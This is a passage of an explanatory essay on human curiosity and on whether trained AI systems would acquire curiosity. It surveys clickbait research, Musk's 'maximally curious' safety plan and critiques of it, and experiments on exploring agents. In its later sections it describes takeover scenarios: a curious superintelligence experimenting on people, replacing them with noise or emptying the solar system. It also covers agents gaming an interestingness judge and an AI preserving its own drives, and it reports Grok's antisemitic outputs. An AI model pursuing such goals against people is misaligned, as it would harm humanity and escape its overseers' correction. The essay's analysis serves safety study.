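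The best evidence about such headlines comes from Upworthy, an American website that became famous for them in the early 2010s. It showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. In 2021, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues published an archive of 32,487 of these experiments. Claire Robertson and colleagues used it in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%, or about 23 more clicks for every 1,000.

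Headlines that withhold too much can backfire. In *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), Marianne Aubin Le Quéré and Matias measured how much a headline reveals by how concrete its words are. They found that vagueness helps only up to a point, beyond which making a headline more concrete improves its performance. Information-gap theory predicts this, because a headline such as "You need to see this" gives readers too little to know what they are missing, like the student who faces a trivia question with 1,000 possible answers.

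Like the device that encrypts a billion zeros and then reveals the key, clickbait creates ignorance so that someone can have the satisfaction of removing it. The headline writer leaves out a fact, and the reader has to click to find it. The reader at least learns something new, although the writer could have put it in the headline.

### Where people differ from the formal drives

In all these cases, curiosity depends on a signal that usually accompanies useful learning but can occur without it. For most of human history, a nagging question was likely to be about something nearby, such as a noise in the bushes or a neighbour's strange behaviour, and answering it was often useful. Shock pens and clickbait produce the same feeling, but the answers aren't useful. Similarly, the encryption device produces compression progress without useful learning.

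Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that curiosity serves to acquire knowledge that will be valuable later. Which questions should arouse it therefore depends on the environment. Learning more about partly familiar things is useful when a person is likely to meet them again, while exploring new things is more useful when past experience does little to predict what will come next. This could explain why some experiments find a preference for novelty and others a preference for moderate complexity. The account also treats human curiosity as a rough guide to the value of information, which none of the formal drives is designed to estimate.

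Human curiosity also wears off. Shin and Kim liken it to an appetite that a specific piece of information satisfies, and Loewenstein notes how quickly it passes. The formal drives stop rewarding a particular thing once there is nothing left to learn from it, but a person gets tired of the whole activity. The students with the unmarked pens stopped after about five pens, although the rest were just as uncertain. Tiredness doesn't protect people completely, since a new headline can revive their curiosity and they may go on clicking for an hour.

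People also tend to prefer information that fits together. In an experiment described in Smus's notes, people clicked on squares in a grid to uncover what was behind them. They uncovered more squares when the squares formed a single picture of an animal than when each hid a different animal. An agent rewarded for information gain would usually prefer the different animals, because each new piece of a single picture is partly predictable from the others. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* also reports that people pay more attention to structured than to random information.

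Much everyday curiosity is about other people, from gossip to the characters in novels. Kang and colleagues think curiosity about people may work differently from curiosity about trivia, so their results may not apply to it. The formal drives give no special weight to information about people.

Hardly anyone wants to read a table of random digits. Information-gap theory suggests this is because the digits don't answer a question anybody has asked. But context can create such a question. If someone seals six random digits in an envelope and says that nobody may open it, many people will want to look, even though these digits are fewer and no more useful than those in the table. So people ignore random information until something draws their attention to a particular piece that they lack.

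People also care about how they get information. Hsiung (2023) notes that curious people often preferred a hint to the full answer and that they avoid spoilers. The formal drives give an agent little reason to prefer hints. If four hints each halve the number of possible answers, from 16 down to one, they provide 4 bits in total, the same as hearing the answer at once. An impatient agent would want the answer immediately. People seem to enjoy working it out, and a reader who skips to the last page of a detective novel misses most of that pleasure.

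*The demand for and avoidance of information* argues that people seek information about questions they like thinking about and avoid it for questions they don't. For example, an investor may eagerly check a portfolio when the market is rising and avoid checking it when the market is falling. An agent driven by information gain would check equally often in both cases if it were equally uncertain.

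Other motives also hold curiosity back. In the experiment with magic tricks, people gambled less when a shock was more likely. Hsee and Ruan showed people blurred pictures of insects that they could click to reveal. When people first had to predict how they would feel, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier. So even thinking briefly about the consequences can weaken curiosity. In an artificial agent, other motives might only limit the time it spends on encrypted zeros.

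People can also regret having looked. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, note that people strongly want to know what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though finding out can make them feel regret. Someone who has spent an evening on clickbait may wish they had read a book, because they can compare the evening with other things they care about. By the standard of compression progress, however, an evening with the encryption device is very successful.

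### The closest formal drive

Learning progress is the formal drive closest to human curiosity, at least for activities that last more than a few minutes. Adults and young children tend to stay with tasks at which they are improving. People also separately seek novelty, which may draw them to random places that a learner seeking only progress would leave.

Learning progress doesn't explain curiosity about single facts nearly as well. Someone who clicks a pen to find out whether it will give a shock isn't getting better at anything. Information gain explains why they click, since they learn something by doing it, but it can't explain why people are less curious about a question when they have no idea of the answer. Information-gap theory covers both cases, but it has no formula for how large a gap people will feel.

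Human curiosity resembles a drive for learning progress, which also rewards an agent for memorising a random table, so people might enjoy memorising one too if they were good at it. Some people do memorise thousands of digits of π, which are effectively random for this purpose, and part of the appeal may be feeling themselves improve. Most people improve so slowly at such tasks that they soon give up.

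Human limits may therefore explain some of what looks like good taste in people's curiosity. Someone who clicked an unmarked pen every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years to collect a billion bits. An agent can read that many from a disk in about a second. Nobody has been able to observe what people would choose to learn at that speed, so we can't learn from experiments on people whether they would still prefer explanations.

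## What kind of curiosity a trained AI might have

The formal drives help predict what a curious AI would do only if real AIs end up with something like them. An AI could become curious in at least three ways. Its designers could write a formula, such as the one for information gain, into its objective. They could instead reward behavior that looks curious to them and let training produce a motive. Or the AI could absorb a sense of what is interesting from the enormous amount of human writing that language models learn from. The best-known proposal for a curious AI doesn't specify any of these methods.

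### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported he wanted it to build an AI whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe. Musk thought such an AI would be safe. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him as saying that a "maximally curious" AI would be pro-humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

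A more careful defence of the idea is based on how fast an agent can learn. An agent would soon learn most of what it could from a rock, but it could keep learning from a forest, which changes in ways that an observer can only partly predict. An agent that wanted to keep learning would therefore have a reason to protect living things, especially people, who keep inventing new things to learn about. But it might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone, and it might destroy something before finding out how interesting it was. It could also turn to invented games instead of living things, since a computer can produce new games very quickly.

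Alexander compares people under a curious AI to fruit flies, which interest many scientists but seldom benefit from it. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out. An AI might likewise find human happiness interesting for a while, or it might scan everybody and study simulations that take fewer resources. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way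 to discover truths.

Musk repeated the idea in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread. He said it would also want to see where humanity was heading. Patel asked why people should be the most interesting arrangement of atoms when the AI could turn them into something else. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra, identical robots and would lose the information associated with humanity.

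Musk is right that copies add little, since a million identical robots take hardly more bits to describe than one. But Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. By some of the formal measures, it wouldn't need a million designs, because stamping a different random pattern on each robot would add plenty of new information. The AI could also store the information about people without keeping them alive. Musk said that "these things are only probabilities", and that he didn't expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent.

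In October 2026, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principles for making AI safe were truth-seeking and curiosity about the universe. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, summarises his hope that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution and watch people from a distance, as if they were chimpanzees in a nature reserve. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*, he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

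All of this assumes that an AI would find roughly the same things interesting as people do, which depends on how the AI became curious.

### Writing in a formula

When designers use a formula for curiosity, we can at least work out in advance what an ideal agent would look for. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would have a "curiosity-superstimulus" that people would find very boring. In biology, a superstimulus is an exaggerated object that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural one does, such as an oversized fake egg that a bird would rather sit on than its own.

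Alexander's example is random noise, which is more complex than people by some measures, including entropy. A puddle's entropy more than doubles when it evaporates, because the molecules of a gas can be in many more places, so an AI that valued entropy would prefer the vapour. The other formulas have superstimuli described earlier: the disk of random digits for information gain, Yudkowsky's encrypted zeros for compression progress, and invented games for epiplexity. Alexander offered his suspicion as a guess, and it holds for each of these formulas.

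AI companies have built today's language models without such a formula, by training them to predict text and then rewarding them for good answers and completed tasks. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an AI that improved itself without human help would need a measure of what is interesting. Such an AI would alternate between learning from data and generating new data or problems to learn from. With no person to filter this material, the AI's abilities could collapse if it generated the material carelessly.

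Some language-model agents already use a formula to choose what to practise. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven et al., 2025) describes an agent with a large collection of goals written in words. The agent predicts how much progress it would make on each goal and practises accordingly. Earlier methods either struggled with so many goals or relied on experts to sort them into categories. This agent uses its own language model to learn which goals are related, so if it were getting better at one kind of word problem, it could expect progress on similar ones. With this method, the agent mastered every goal in the collection.

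Learning progress led this agent to worthwhile skills partly because people had chosen the goals. If those goals had included reciting pages of random digits, the agent would have had the same reason to practise that for as long as it kept improving.

### Rewarding curious behaviour

Designers could also avoid formulas and reward an AI for acting curious. Alexander imagines that after many rounds of this training, the AI finds hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity its designers can think of. But many different motives would produce the same behaviour, and the designers can't tell which one the AI has.

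| What the AI might want | Why it looks curious in training | What it might do with more power |
|---|---|---|
| To know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on those that interest people | It explores Guatemala and Neptune | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be wrong about |
| To know about things that already exist | It investigates whatever it finds | Stop people from having children, who would only complicate things |
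| To be around complex things | It prefers people to moon rocks | Replace people with random noise |

It is just as hard to tell by watching an AI whether it seeks understanding or arbitrary information. An AI that wanted to know how the Maya built their cities would excavate them, and so would one that wanted a complete inventory of the stones. Designers would see a difference only after the excavation, when the first AI would start comparing the cities with others and the second would start cataloguing the gravel.

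Designers could try to reward the AI for explaining things and not for collecting facts, which should help. But they would need to recognise a good explanation, and the AI might learn to produce whatever impressed them.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok, xAI's chatbot, as an early sign of trouble. When xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. They conclude that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its developers want. But the incident is only weak evidence about curiosity, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions and had not been training it to investigate.

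*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of training more directly. The researchers put language-model agents into three simulated worlds: a household, a world with scientific rules to discover, and a crafting game with hidden recipes. They told the agents to explore freely and gather as much useful information as they could in 100 steps. Each world had a list of checkpoints, such as reachable places, important objects and ways to use them, and an agent's score was the share it found.

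| Model | Average share of checkpoints found |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% |

Rewarding the two small Qwen models for completing tasks made them explore less. Ye and colleagues then gave the models no task in about one in six training attempts, and rewarded them in those attempts for the share of checkpoints they found. The models explored more efficiently and did better at their tasks. After this mixed training, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks, or 79.5% if it could look around first, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone.

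This training can produce exploration, but the reward has little to do with understanding because every checkpoint counts equally. Suppose a world has 20 checkpoints: 19 objects to find and one rule that explains how they behave. An agent that finds all the objects but misses the rule scores 95%, while one that works out the rule from two objects scores 15%. If a drive formed under this reward, it might be closer to a wish to find everything than to a wish to understand how the world works. The researchers' list would keep the agent away from pointless details during training, but the agent wouldn't have the list afterwards.

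It is also unclear whether the agents acquired a drive, since the researchers had told them to explore. But some of the habit carried over to ordinary tasks. In failed attempts, Ye and colleagues measured an information-seeking rate of 7.5% for agents with the mixed training and 1.0% for agents trained only on tasks. The mixed training also cut the rate of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9%.

### Would a capable AI keep its curiosity?

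*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that even if training produced a curiosity drive, a superintelligence might replace it with calculations of the value of information. They point out that human curiosity is poorly adapted to modern science. People long accepted Thor's anger as the explanation for lightning, and students are often bored by the mathematics that actually explains lightning.

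They also doubt that an AI without a curiosity drive would want to add one. They compare such an AI to a person considering a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't make the person better at buying groceries, and might make them worse if they couldn't stop opening and closing the door.

The argument is less convincing for an AI that values learning for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It would refuse to become an AI that valued happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that valued learning would have the same reason to keep its curiosity, because without it there would be less learning. It might calculate the value of information efficiently, but it would still count learning among its goals. Greater efficiency would be more likely to remove curiosity that was only a habit serving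 other goals.

Much therefore depends on whether language models acquire some useful strategies as ends, as humans did, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede may happen. They add in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth finding out. The experiments by Ye and colleagues make this plausible. Success at tasks did not by itself make the small models explore, but a direct reward for exploring did, and it also changed how they behaved on tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 explored thoroughly without this training, although its developer may have rewarded something similar.

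Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI had an instinct like curiosity, it would differ from the human one. They make the same argument about boredom, which keeps people from doing one thing forever. They argue that an AI can get the practical benefit of variety without feeling bored. For example, a superintelligence that wants as much tasty cheesecake as possible might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it found. In *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, they add that even an AI that felt boredom wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human.

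Whether an AI collected arbitrary information would depend heavily on what bored it. To most people, page 41 of a table of random digits is more of the same after page 40, even though nobody could have predicted its digits, because the differences between the pages don't matter to them. An AI that counted things as the same only when they matched exactly would find every page new. Another AI might count everything that obeys the same physical laws as the same, and so have no interest in biology. The formal drives don't specify which differences should count. For people, evolution settled this in ways that suited their lives.

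### Learning what people find interesting

Language models are trained on what people write about these differences, so designers may not need to define them. This is why Zhang and colleagues used language models to choose an agent's tasks in OMNI.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this idea by having a language model invent new tasks and write the code for the worlds in which an agent will attempt them. The model can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so it works from a few related ones. After it writes a task, the system finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and a language model judges whether the new one is interestingly different, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. The paper compares this to how researchers get an idea from a few earlier works, then check the literature to see whether it is new. Judging a task is often easier than inventing a good one,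 so this check can catch mistakes made when the task was invented.

A judge like this would probably reject most of the superstimuli. It would see a new page of random digits, or another billion encrypted zeros, as a minor variation on the last. It might even have doubts about the thousandth invented game. So of the three ways an AI could become curious, learning from human text gives it the best chance of preferring the law of gravitation to random digits.

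Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method works in practice, though they doubt that human judgment is a good guide to what a machine can learn from. They also object that language models have no special insight into how much they could still learn from something, so they have to judge it from the outside. The agent in *MAGELLAN* partly meets this objection because it learns to predict its own progress, though only at reaching goals and not at compressing data. A designer could combine the two methods by using human ideas of what is interesting to narrow down the subjects, and the agent's expected progress to choose which of them to study first.

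A deeper problem is that a language model can predict what people find interesting without being interested in it. *OMNI-EPIC* uses a language model's judgment of what is interesting to choose an agent's tasks, but the agent doesn't have to share that judgment. If designers rewarded a powerful agent for satisfying the judge, it might look for superstimuli that the judge wrongly rated as highly interesting. Human writing also contains a great deal of clickbait, so a model can learn from it what captures people's attention as well as what they think is worth knowing.

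### Agents without a task

Researchers can look for a motive more directly by giving an agent no task and watching what it does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each, for ten cycles per run. Szeider told each model that it could do what it wanted. Each could store notes for later cycles and message a human operator.

The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven runs, including all those with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents gave themselves projects. One o3 agent studied how ants find routes by following scent trails and proposed a "negative" scent that would warn of bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a simulation and found four mistakes in its own code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the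 other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agents philosophised about their own nature. One started with the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship when all its planks have been replaced, and moved on to theories of consciousness.

None of these patterns involved collecting arbitrary facts. The agents chose subjects that people like to write about, which Szeider thinks is most plausibly explained by their training on human text. But the instructions also described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", which encouraged it to look curious. The agents couldn't run their own code and had no files to read at the start, so they had little to investigate except themselves and ideas they already had. That may be one reason so many of them turned to introspection.

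Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents more to explore by building four sets of files that imitated public service records, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing plans. They ran ten models, mostly small or older ones, for up to 50 turns at a time. In the 1,800 runs with open-ended instructions, such as "Do what you want," the agents read the records 96.9% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 18.7% of the time.

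The details suggest that this behavior was not pure curiosity, although at first the agents seem to read everything and want nothing else. Across all 2,400 runs, including 600 in which the agents had to write a summary, 27.3% of turns went to rereading files and only 7.9% to reading the records for the first time. The files never changed unless the agent changed them, so a second reading added no information, and none of the main formal drives would have rewarded it. An agent that wanted information gain could also have run Python code to calculate new results indefinitely, but the agents ran code in only 3.0% of turns.

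Many of the agents seem to have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, though it had no way to ask a person for one. Others got stuck, such as a Llama model that spent 36 of its 50 turns in one run listing the contents of folders. Claude Sonnet 4 was more orderly and typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. The Kozachek and Srivastava results may therefore reflect the limits of small models more than what a capable one would want to know.

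Neither study offered its agents a large store of random data alongside a pattern they could explain. Language models would probably ignore random data at first, because people seldom write enthusiastically about random digits. Further training could change this. Most current models learn first from human text and then from rewards, and experiments by Ye and colleagues show that rewards can make a model explore less or more. If designers rewarded a model heavily for finding anything new, it might start with human interests and gradually lose them, since random data would always be the easiest place to find something new.
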